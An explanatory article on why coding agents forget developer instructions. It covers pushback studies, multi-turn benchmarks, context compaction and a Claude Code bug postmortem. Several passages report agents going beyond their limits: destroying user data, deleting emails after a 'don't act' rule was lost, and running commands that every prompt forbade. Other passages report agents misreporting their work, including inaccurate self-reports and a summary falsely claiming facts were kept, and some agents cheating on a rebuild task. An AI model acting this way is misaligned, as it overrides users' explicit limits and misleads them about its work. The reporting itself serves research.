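Episodes usually wasted developers' time and reduced their trust in the agent. 90.50% of episodes did no damage to the project, and 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In the worst of the published examples, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent changed the login service's settings, which destroyed existing user data. After the developer objected furiously, it proposed changes that would have deleted the user database again. Tang and colleagues use this to illustrate a broken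 constraint. That is odd because their codebook requires a rule that the developer stated literally, while their description of the example refers to one that the agent should have inferred.

A session was more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same repository had contained at least one (a probability of 0.519, compared with 0.336 otherwise). The first problem did not necessarily cause the second. Some projects are harder than others, and some developers object more readily, so their sessions would tend to resemble each other anyway.

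The evidence that the same kinds of fault return is somewhat better. When two neighbouring sessions both had problems, every symptom was repeated from the first to the second more often than chance would predict. Faulty code recurred 1.61 times as often as expected by chance, and malformed commands 4.10 times as often. One developer's agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, does not accept. The agent corrected itself after the developer pasted the error message, but a new session would start without that exchange. These figures track categories of fault, so they don't show how often a developer had to give the identical correction twice.

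The number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, with a fitted decline of about 8 episodes per 1,000 turns each month. Tang and colleagues give only a combined trend for the rate, so part of the decline may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions, which have lower rates throughout.

Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes. The increase in broken constraints is statistically significant in each setting separately, so a change in the mix of sessions can't fully explain it. The increase in inaccurate self-reports is significant only when the settings are combined. A larger share of command-line sessions, where this fault is more common, could have produced it without any change in the agents.

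A type of fault can also become less frequent while its share of all faults grows. If the overall fault rate halved while broken constraints rose from 30% to 45% of faults, a developer would still see a quarter fewer broken constraints per turn.

SWE-chat's pushback rate stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. The two periods overlap by only four months, so this doesn't contradict the earlier decline. Agents may have improved in 2026 without lowering the rate, because developers may give better agents harder work.

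### Experienced users correct more precisely

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, provides some evidence that the work became harder. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

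The analysis mainly examines whether users' knowledge of the task affects success. A model rated each user's expertise in the specific task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, so an accountant who had never used Python could be rated an expert if the task was to automate a set of accounting rules. The strictest outcome was "verified success", which required a judgement that the session had succeeded and firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval.

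| Outcome | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

These comparisons control for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job. Most of the advantage comes from a working knowledge of the task, and experts do only slightly better than intermediate users. A background in programming matters less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

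The ratings are somewhat circular. Expertise is judged partly by whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way round, so a user whose corrections succeed is more likely to look like an expert. It is also judged by what the user asks Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also creates the kind of evidence that verified success requires. The gap between 15% and 33% may therefore overstate how much expertise changes the quality of the work. The difference in partial success is less affected by this second problem.

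Pushback is hard to read as a simple measure of failure, because it may also depend on the user. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to the agent's work. This type accounts for 39.2% of sessions, according to the project's website, SWE-chat (2026). A novice with the same agent might push back less because they don't notice the problem or have given up.

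### Who is missing

SWE-chat and the Tang study draw on public repositories whose owners chose to publish their conversations. They include almost no conversations from private company projects like those at AMD, where the code may be older and less well documented. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from Entire's own repository, so a single company's staff and contributors considerably influence the results. Anthropic's sample does not depend on public repositories, but outsiders can't check the individual sessions, and it leaves out automated runs and editors made by other companies.

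The data also leave out problems that developers fix without comment. Correcting a small error by hand may take less time than writing a message. Tang and colleagues expect this to happen more with minor coding errors than with broken constraints, which usually provoke a complaint. If they are right, the real proportion of faulty code is probably higher than 17.82%, and that of broken constraints is probably lower than 38.33%.

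Both samples also consist mainly of conversations. Some developers instead give an agent a task to complete in the background and look at the result later. Nadi (2026) studied 7,581 pull requests that GitHub Copilot wrote this way and found no human intervention in 58% of them (*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*). When developers did step in, the median was two rounds. Some had to repeat themselves within a pull request or across several attempts at the same one. A pull request without comments might have been good enough to accept, or the developer might have ignored it.

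Neither of the two main studies can compare models. SpecStory's exports do not record which model produced a reply, and in the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, about 95% of the replies with a recorded model came from Claude models. Tang and colleagues' data end in April 2026 and the current version of SWE-chat ends on 4 September, so neither study covers models released after those dates.

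## Do models do worse when a task is given in stages?

Harder tasks tend to cause more mistakes and also take more turns, so researchers can't tell from session logs whether giving a task in stages makes models do worse. They can test this by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models and six kinds of task in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Performance was on average 39% lower when the task came in pieces. They posted the first version of the paper in May 2025, so the models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from early 2025. Later studies have used similar designs on newer models and larger programming jobs.

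### One instruction, several messages

The researchers took existing test questions that state every requirement at once and split each into pieces, which they call shards. One question asks for a Python function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. In the split version, the user first asks for the function, and later messages add that the input is a list of whole numbers, that the balance starts at zero, and that the function should return True or False. A language model did the first round of splitting and rewording, and the researchers then checked every result by hand.

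A model playing the user had the whole list and revealed at most one piece per turn. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so if the model being tested asked about the starting balance, it would normally get an answer. The tested model could attempt a solution at any turn and was scored on its best attempt. This scoring favours the staged version, because the single-message version allows only one attempt.

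In two control conditions, the model received everything in one message, either as the original question or as a bullet list of all the pieces. Models scored 95.1% as well with the list as with the original, so the rewording can't explain much of the 39% drop. The drop also can't be explained by requirements missing from the model's input. The tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens in total, and most needed fewer than 8,000, so every requirement was still in the input when the model gave its last answer.

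The 39% figure averages the percentage falls across all the models and tasks. The paper's introduction also gives a drop from 90% to 65%, but that is a fall of only 28% and does not match the detailed results. The average is a little misleading for developers because the falls varied so much by task. The detailed scores imply an average fall of about 29% for Python functions and about 59% for database queries. On Python functions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 65.6 and GPT-4.1 from 96.6 to 72.6.

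Laban and colleagues also tested two models on translation from German, giving them two new sentences in each turn, and neither did worse. A translator can leave the first two sentences alone when the next two arrive, but a new requirement may change a whole function. If that is the reason, a developer who adds separate features one at a time should have less trouble than one who keeps adding conditions to the same feature.

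### Good runs and bad runs

Models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers ran each instruction ten times with each model in each condition. From the ten scores, all between 0 and 100, they calculated three quantities:

- The average is the sum of the scores divided by ten.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which indicates how well the model does in a good run.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

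Here are two sets of invented scores for a model that summarises the same documents ten times:

| Condition | Ten scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| In stages | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 − 20 = 70 |

In this example, the average falls by a third, but a good run is still nearly as good as before. The real results were similar. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same staged instruction typically differed by about 50 points. The more capable models were also more reliable when they received the task in a single message, but all the models were about equally unreliable when they received it in stages.

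The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are measured. Four of the six tasks, including both programming tasks, have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model's successes on an instruction fall from ten in ten runs to eight, its aptitude stays at 100 but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. With only two successes, both numbers would still be 100. A "small loss of aptitude" therefore means only that the models could still sometimes succeed.

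Reducing randomness did not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model almost always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 when the task was given in a single message and about 30 when it was given in stages. A one-word difference in an early reply can change all the later replies.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Based on the simulated conversations, Laban and colleagues suggest four reasons why models do worse when a task is given in stages. One is that models often answer too early. When the first full attempt at a Python or maths task came in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. An early answer has to include guesses about requirements the user hasn't mentioned yet, which is similar to Karpathy's complaint about wrong assumptions.

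When a task is given in stages, models rely too much on their earlier attempts. They add to a wrong answer when they should discard part of it, so their answers get longer. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in staged conversations than when the whole task came in one message (850 characters against 668).

Models also neglect the middle of the conversation. In one task, the user supplied new documents in every turn and the model wrote an updated summary with citations. By turn 8, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to those from turn 1, but only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3. The stronger models showed less of this effect. In the rehearsal-room project, a model would be similarly likely to neglect the rule about UTC, which came in turn 3 of 40.

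The fourth cause is long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. On Python functions, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3, and the fifth with the longest scored 42.5. This is better evidence than the comparison of early and late answers, because the researchers compared each model's runs of the same instruction with one another. In the earlier comparison, early answers may have come more often from certain kinds of problem, so we can't tell how much scores would rise if models waited before answering.

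Repeating earlier requirements should fix the problem if models do worse only because they lose sight of them. The researchers tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on four of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary staged condition and 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every turn. It scored 76.6 when the user instead added a final message that called the earlier answers incorrect and listed every requirement again.

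That final message contained the same requirements as the bullet-list control, in which GPT-4o had scored 90.9. The difference of about 14 points comes from the conversation before the list, including the model's own failed attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 when the list came at the end of a conversation and 84.4 when it was given alone. Repeating all the requirements in the newest message therefore recovered only about half of the loss, which is why the researchers advise users to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

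### Newer models on the same tasks

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues reran four of these tasks on eight models, some old and small and some from 2026. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. They scored only the final answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 39%.

Scores fell much less on Python functions when the task was given in stages. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%, though Claude Sonnet 5 lost more, going from 97% to 88%. The same models still did badly on database queries, where GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43%. But five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the staged database task, although they differ widely in capability. If each had lost track of the task in its own way, such similar scores would be an odd coincidence, so I suspect that something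 in the tasks or the scoring accounts for part of the fall.

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. In the Python task, the user might propose a new function name and then decide to keep the old one. Across all tasks, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points. In about 60% of the new errors, the answer contained the rejected content. In a longer test of four models, accuracy after four rejected proposals was 20.8 points below their ordinary staged score.

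Suppose the rehearsal-room developer had asked in turn 5 whether local times would be simpler, and then decided against them. A model could later use local time because the idea is in its input, even though the rejection is there too. This fault can also occur without stages, since putting a proposal and its rejection in a single message also lowered the score by 7.5 points. However, some of the Python failures may be trivial, because a correct program with the wrong function name counted as a failure.

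The size of the drop also depends on the kind of task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that answer quality fell by only 11.7% on average for questions that a model answers from retrieved documents.

### When the request itself changes

Real developers reveal requirements as they go, but they also revise details and move on to related tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) introduced a test in which the user does all three. The researchers took an existing task as the end of each conversation and invented earlier turns that could have led to it. This lets them grade the final answer with the task's original tests. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask the model to book a table.

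The full version has seven turns, with two changes of each kind. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in per cent:

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User reveals details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User revises details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| User switches tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

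Switching tasks lowered scores most in maths and database queries. The differences were small for bug fixes in real open-source projects, the closest of the four task types to a developer's work. There were only 50 such tasks, so the fall from 86% to 80% means three fewer bugs fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%.

Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, fell to 0% on the bug fixes. The experiment allowed most models only 100 tool calls per turn, but gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 a limit of 200 because they tended to reach the lower one. Agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their 100 calls almost entirely on searching and reading, with fewer than 4% going to running or editing code. The zeros are therefore evidence of wasted effort, but they don't measure how well the models understood the request.

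Tack and colleagues also tested understanding directly by asking GPT 5.1, at the end of each turn in the maths conversations, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two new details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise attribute the earlier results to a mismatch over what the user intends.

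When every message restated the user's current request in full, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. The model had all the necessary text with or without the restatement, so most of the loss came from trouble working out which parts of the conversation still applied.

### Whole coding jobs

The tasks in Laban's experiment were short, and the models had no files to read or tests to run. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) came much closer to a real session. It adapted 75 difficult tasks, each with a real codebase, from three existing benchmarks. A simulated user opens with a vague request, approves a plan, inspects the agent's code and then asks for one change at a time. Its manner is based on the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat.

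The same tests graded the final code in both conditions:

| Model | Full instructions at the start | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The staged jobs also cost two to three and a half times as much for the models with known prices.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran the staged version twice but the single-message version only once, because of the expense. For the two strongest models, the drop in the staged version is too large to be chance. Opus 4.8's 95% confidence interval is 20% to 34% in stages and, by the same method, about 40% to 62% with a single message. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference is about two tasks out of 75 and could easily be noise.

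GPT 5.5 then labelled the causes of failure in 287 runs. Forgotten requirements made up about a third of the labels and technical bugs another third. In one case, the user wanted a message-handling program to notify any consumer (a process that receives messages) that lost its place. Later the user asked for a way to promote a consumer by hand. The agent added this, but its code didn't notify the displaced consumer.

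"Forgotten" here means only that an earlier requirement is missing from the final code. Like "context loss" in the Tang study, the label doesn't show whether the requirement was still in the input. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed on average more than 90% of each task's goals by the end, according to a model that graded their code, but one missing detail or bug can be enough to fail a task.

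About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulator had never mentioned, which is probably not the agent's fault. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failures were due only to these omissions, a simulator that mentioned every requirement would raise its staged score to about 35%, which would still leave a large gap. This estimate is rough because the labels cover all five models, including Kimi K2.6, which often submitted its work before the user had finished.

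A more serious weakness is the lack of a control like Laban's bullet list. The single-message agents received the exact original specification, while the others received the simulator's version of it. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a simulator that gave more information, and in their published example its opening message contained most of the specification. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 still solved only 29.3% of the tasks. The experiment can't show whether a few later messages are enough to cause most of the drop in performance or whether the simulator's paraphrases left out details that the tests required.

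The number of stages also seems to matter less than what the user reveals in them. Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of tasks when GPT 5.5 simulated the user and 22.7% when Opus 4.7 did, even though GPT 5.5 sent it nearly twice as many messages. GPT 5.5 inspected the code more thoroughly and was more likely to mention everything the task required.

### How many corrections does an agent need?

A pass rate doesn't measure the developer's effort. In *SWE-Together* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, and counted how often a simulated user had to correct each agent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint that something may be wrong counts as 0.2. The simulator works from the original user's messages and sends each one only when the new agent's behaviour calls for it.

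Even Claude Opus 4.8, which needed the fewest corrections of the seven models, averaged 1.38 per task and passed 63% of the time. MiniMax-2.7 averaged 2.17 corrections and passed 40% of the time. Across the seven, models with higher pass rates tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92), partly because poor work gives the user more to correct. The study had no version in which the whole task was given in a single message, so it doesn't show how many of the corrections were due to staging.

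In November 2026, Kim and colleagues replayed 58 recorded sessions with five newer models in SWE-WhatIf. They combined success and effort in one score, which is the percentage of goals met multiplied by the ratio of the real user's follow-up messages plus one to the simulated user's follow-up messages plus one. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed seven follow-ups, where the real user sent five, would score 80 × 6/8 = 60.

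Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 81.6, and GPT-6 Sol third with 77.2, but the order depended on how the user worked. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the session, and fourth on the 23 where some requests did, for example because a test had failed. It also ranked first when the user's opening message was detailed, but third when the message was brief. Kim and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so the exact positions in these small groups are uncertain. Still, developers who write a full specification at the start might reasonably prefer a different agent from those who work it out along the way.

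### Simulated users and real ones

All of these results depend on a model imitating a user. Wu and colleagues showed four judges pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with their simulator, and asked which session had the real user. The judges chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues found larger differences when they compared simulators with the recorded users message by message. In 96% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real user had intervened, so its correction counts may be too low. In 70% of its replays, SWE-INTERACT's simulator asked for extra work the real user never requested, which may make its sessions harder than real ones. These percentages come from labels assigned by a model. Kim and colleagues were also comparing the simulators with their own, which asked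 for extra work in 52% of replays.

Sixteen developers then read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three complained that the simulated messages kept repeating a demand that they themselves would have dropped.

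## How do earlier decisions drop out of the model's input?

Laban and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks given in stages, even with every requirement in their input. On a long project, a requirement can also be missing from the input. The rehearsal-room developer's two rules from turn 3, to store all times in UTC and add no new libraries, could have disappeared from the input by turn 40 in several ways.

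### Decisions the agent never received

The simplest way to lose earlier decisions is to start a new session. If the developer closes the terminal after turn 39 and opens a new session the next morning, the request about cancellations becomes turn 1 of a session in which nobody has mentioned UTC. Resuming the old session would restore the history, but the harness would have to shorten it sooner than in a new session.

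Many developers put off starting a new session for this reason. *Context Anchoring* (Garg, 2026) proposes asking whether the developer could close the current conversation and start a new one without anxiety. If not, some decisions probably exist only in that conversation.

Earlier decisions can also drop out in the middle of a turn. Claude Code sometimes hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that has its own context window and normally starts without the conversation so far. If the main agent asks a subagent to "add a timestamp for cancellations" and leaves out the two rules, the subagent is in much the same position as a new session.

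Other decisions never reach any agent. Suppose the developer and a colleague agreed over lunch to use UTC, and neither typed it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can access the project's files, the terminal, the record of saved changes, the instruction file, its own saved notes and any outside services the developer has connected. The lunch conversation isn't in any of these. The developer remembers the decision, so the agent's mistake feels like forgetting.

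The model has no access to a colleague's session either. Garg warns that when two developers work on one feature, the second developer's agent may propose something the first has already rejected. The agent can rarely discover the rejection from the code, because a rejected option, like the ban on new libraries, leaves little trace there.

Explaining everything again takes time, but good figures are scarce. Microsoft's *I Wasted 68 Minutes a Day Re-Explaining My Code* (2026) gives one sales engineer's estimate, and the post promotes the engineer's own memory tool.

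### Who writes the summary, and when

Compaction can remove a decision while the session continues. In Codex, the harness sends the model the entire conversation history and a fixed prompt, and the model writes a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* reports that most popular agents do much the same, and that Codex warns users after compaction that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

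Compaction usually starts when the history fills 90–95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Codex can compact before a turn begins, or partway through one if tool calls have filled the window (Rombaut). The agent could therefore start a turn with the developer's original words and finish it with a summary of them.

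Harnesses also differ in what they keep besides the summary. Gemini CLI keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word, which would not preserve a message from turn 3 of 40. Barbaste and colleagues found in Mistral Vibe's source code that the agent puts earlier user messages back after compaction, which should help a great deal to keep early decisions in the model's input.

After summarizing the conversation, Claude Code rereads the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited, up to five. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its name (Anthropic). If the booking code is among the five and short enough, the model's input again includes the examples of `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. The ban on new libraries stays in the input only if the summary includes it.

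### What the summaries leave out

The best measurement from real projects comes from Salle and colleagues, who studied 44 SWE-chat sessions in which Claude Code had compacted the history at least once. One model listed the 269 constraints that developers had given before the compaction, and another checked whether each appeared in the next summary. The summaries had dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% when a model from a different family did the check.

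Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as orders not to touch something. These percentages are rough because the 269 constraints were split across seven categories, but a sixfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the rehearsal-room project, the library ban is probably at greater risk of being dropped than the UTC rule, because the ban is purely a prohibition and the UTC rule partly describes the product.

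Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. Without the library ban, it can still continue, but it won't do the task correctly. In a separate experiment, models omitted many constraints that should persist, even though the harness's prompt explicitly asked for them.

Agents in that experiment had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the old program in new code. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left 0.51 of these three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

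Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that a missing rule can change what an agent does. They asked an agent running OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions when it received a neutral message such as "continue".

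The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, which made deletion much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with two of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also planted rules in long conversations and found that only 17% survived on average. This is far below the 81% survival rate in SWE-chat, but the two studies measured different things. The 17% includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. The other methods used small or inexpensive models, most of which reduced about 100,000 tokens to a few hundred. The SWE-chat figure includes feature requirements, which are the easiest to keep, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded the main task.

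Their results are more useful for showing that rules given early are most at risk. With one of the better combinations of model and prompt, a rule survived 36% of the time if it came in the first user message, 57% if it came in the middle and 80% if it came in the last message before compaction.

Losses of reasons and rejected options are harder to count. In Garg's experience, the reasons for a decision are lost before the decision itself. An agent may still have a record of which database the project uses but not why the team chose it, and then propose a design that suits the database the team rejected. This is one engineer's observation, but it fits how these summaries are written, because reasons are long and seldom seem necessary for the next step.

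### Why the work often continues anyway

Long sessions often don't collapse, despite how much compaction loses. Salle and colleagues found no clear change in the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000. But on one benchmark, which required reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later.

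In coding tasks, much of an agent's progress is saved in files it can reread. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through and replaced its history with a summary a tenth as long. Twelve recent models each wrote summaries, and the same agent continued the work from all of them.

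Across coding, web research and office work, the agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it finished 68.5%. It did better on coding, at about 74% on average, and better still when the compaction came late:

| Point of compaction in coding tasks | Summary and edited files | Edited files only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
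| Halfway | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A quarter of the way through, the summary added nothing to what was already in the files, but later it added about 14 points. Web research showed the opposite trend, falling from 52.9% to 34.6%, because the agent's findings were only in the conversation.

These jobs were short, with an average coding history of only 8,800 tokens, which no current harness would need to compact. The agent also had to finish within the number of steps the original run had taken, so it may have failed some jobs only because it took a longer route. In failed runs where the summary had left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done, which a developer would probably also call forgetting.

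According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), when a summary is mostly right, the model tends to treat it as complete and doesn't go back to the files. The agent in turn 40 could find the UTC convention with one search, but it may not run one.

### Fifty-nine compactions in 26 days

Long projects may need many compactions, and after the first, each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that this loses more information each time. In the program-rebuilding experiment, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 out of three at the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Some of that rise may be due to the mix of models, since the later summaries probably came mainly from the GPT models, which dropped more rules anyway.

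One heavy Claude Code user documented 59 compactions in 26 days in issue no. 34556 of the product's public repository. To keep information from being lost, the user eventually built a three-tier file archive, with standing orders for the agent and a program that watched for compactions. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, cites the case as evidence that harnesses lack a proper memory, and notes that the archive worked only with constant manual enforcement. The issue doesn't measure how much information the compactions lost.

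Saha tried to do that with an artificial task. An agent using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts, such as a code for a freeze on software releases, from a file that Saha's test program then deleted. The agent then checked 64 source files, with 108 compactions along the way. Of the 108 summaries, 106, including the first, contained none of the facts. The other two came after the agent happened to find the facts again in a search.

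At the end, the agent still reported all ten. It had searched the session files that the harness saves on disk, although every prompt had forbidden it to run such commands.

In a second run, Saha's own memory software supplied the ten facts again after each of 138 compactions, but the agent lost track of the job itself. It invented a "Phase 52" for a job with 16 phases, and the false numbering carried over from one summary to the next. An error in a summary can be worse than a gap, because the model has no original to compare it with. In a trial run, the model wrote in its summary that it had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them.

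The experiment used one small model and one run of each kind, and the facts were unrelated to checking files, so a good summary might well have omitted them. Saha also ran Claude Sonnet 5 twelve times on a real programming task. The harness compacted the history at least once in every run, and all twelve runs passed the tests. This suggests that one compaction is often harmless to the task, but it is little evidence about the effect of a fifty-ninth.

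### Trimming without a summary

A harness can also make room by deleting selected parts of the history. The mildest version removes old tool output. In Salle and colleagues' test, the harness kept about 40,000 tokens of recent output and replaced older output with a short notice. Scores on the paper-reproduction benchmark hardly changed. The harness kept the developer's messages, so this method would not remove the turn-3 rules. It would remove old printouts of the booking code, but the agent can print that code again.

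Some tools drop the oldest messages, so turn 3 would be among the first removed. Wang and colleagues tested a version that kept only the five most recent turns, and it retained essentially none of the rules they had placed in the first message.

Removing the model's reasoning is riskier, because the agent can't recover it from a file. When Salle and colleagues deleted old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss.

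### The fault that made Claude Code forgetful

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally removed far more reasoning than this from some users' sessions, as its postmortem of 23 April explains. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can still see why it made earlier edits. The server discards its stored computation on that history after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break takes more computation. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three*, Boris Cherny gave an extreme example: after a 900,000-token session sits idle for an hour, one new message could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

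On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make returning to an idle session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Each request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the earlier ones. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current job.

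Suppose the rehearsal-room agent had decided before lunch to put cancellations in a separate database table, because a band might cancel and rebook the same slot. After lunch, the table would still be in the code and the developer's messages would still be in the input, but the reason for the separate table would be gone if it had appeared only in the model's reasoning. The agent might then merge the two tables or work through the question again. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

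The bug probably also undid the saving that the change was meant to provide. Anthropic believes the constant clearing stopped the server from reusing stored computation, which would explain separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too fast.

Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product had all missed it, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated changes, an internal-only experiment with message queues and a change to how reasoning was displayed, also made it hard to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it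 had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The postmortem doesn't give the number of affected sessions. It does describe two other changes that had made Claude Code worse:

| In effect (2026) | Change | Models | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
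| 26 March – 10 April | Old reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| 16 – 20 April | Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

Only the second change removed anything from the conversation history. The first lowered the effort setting, which made the model produce less reasoning, and the third added an instruction with word limits. From 26 March to 7 April, a user could have been affected by both of the first two changes at once.

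### What a complaint about forgetting can show

The weights of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not change throughout, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. A developer who wrote in early April that Opus 4.6 had become forgetful may have described the symptoms accurately but wrongly blamed the model. Nothing on the screen would have shown whether the model was at fault. Even Anthropic, which had the source code and logs, found the first complaints in March hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

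The dates help a little, as they did with the logs in Stella Laurenzo's issue. None of the three changes was in effect from 11 to 15 April, so they can't explain a complaint about a session on those days unless the user was running an old version.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task may fail after compaction for reasons other than lost context, such as a tool timing out, the project changing or the agent ignoring something that was still in its input. It recommends blaming lost context only when the saved record of the session supports that.

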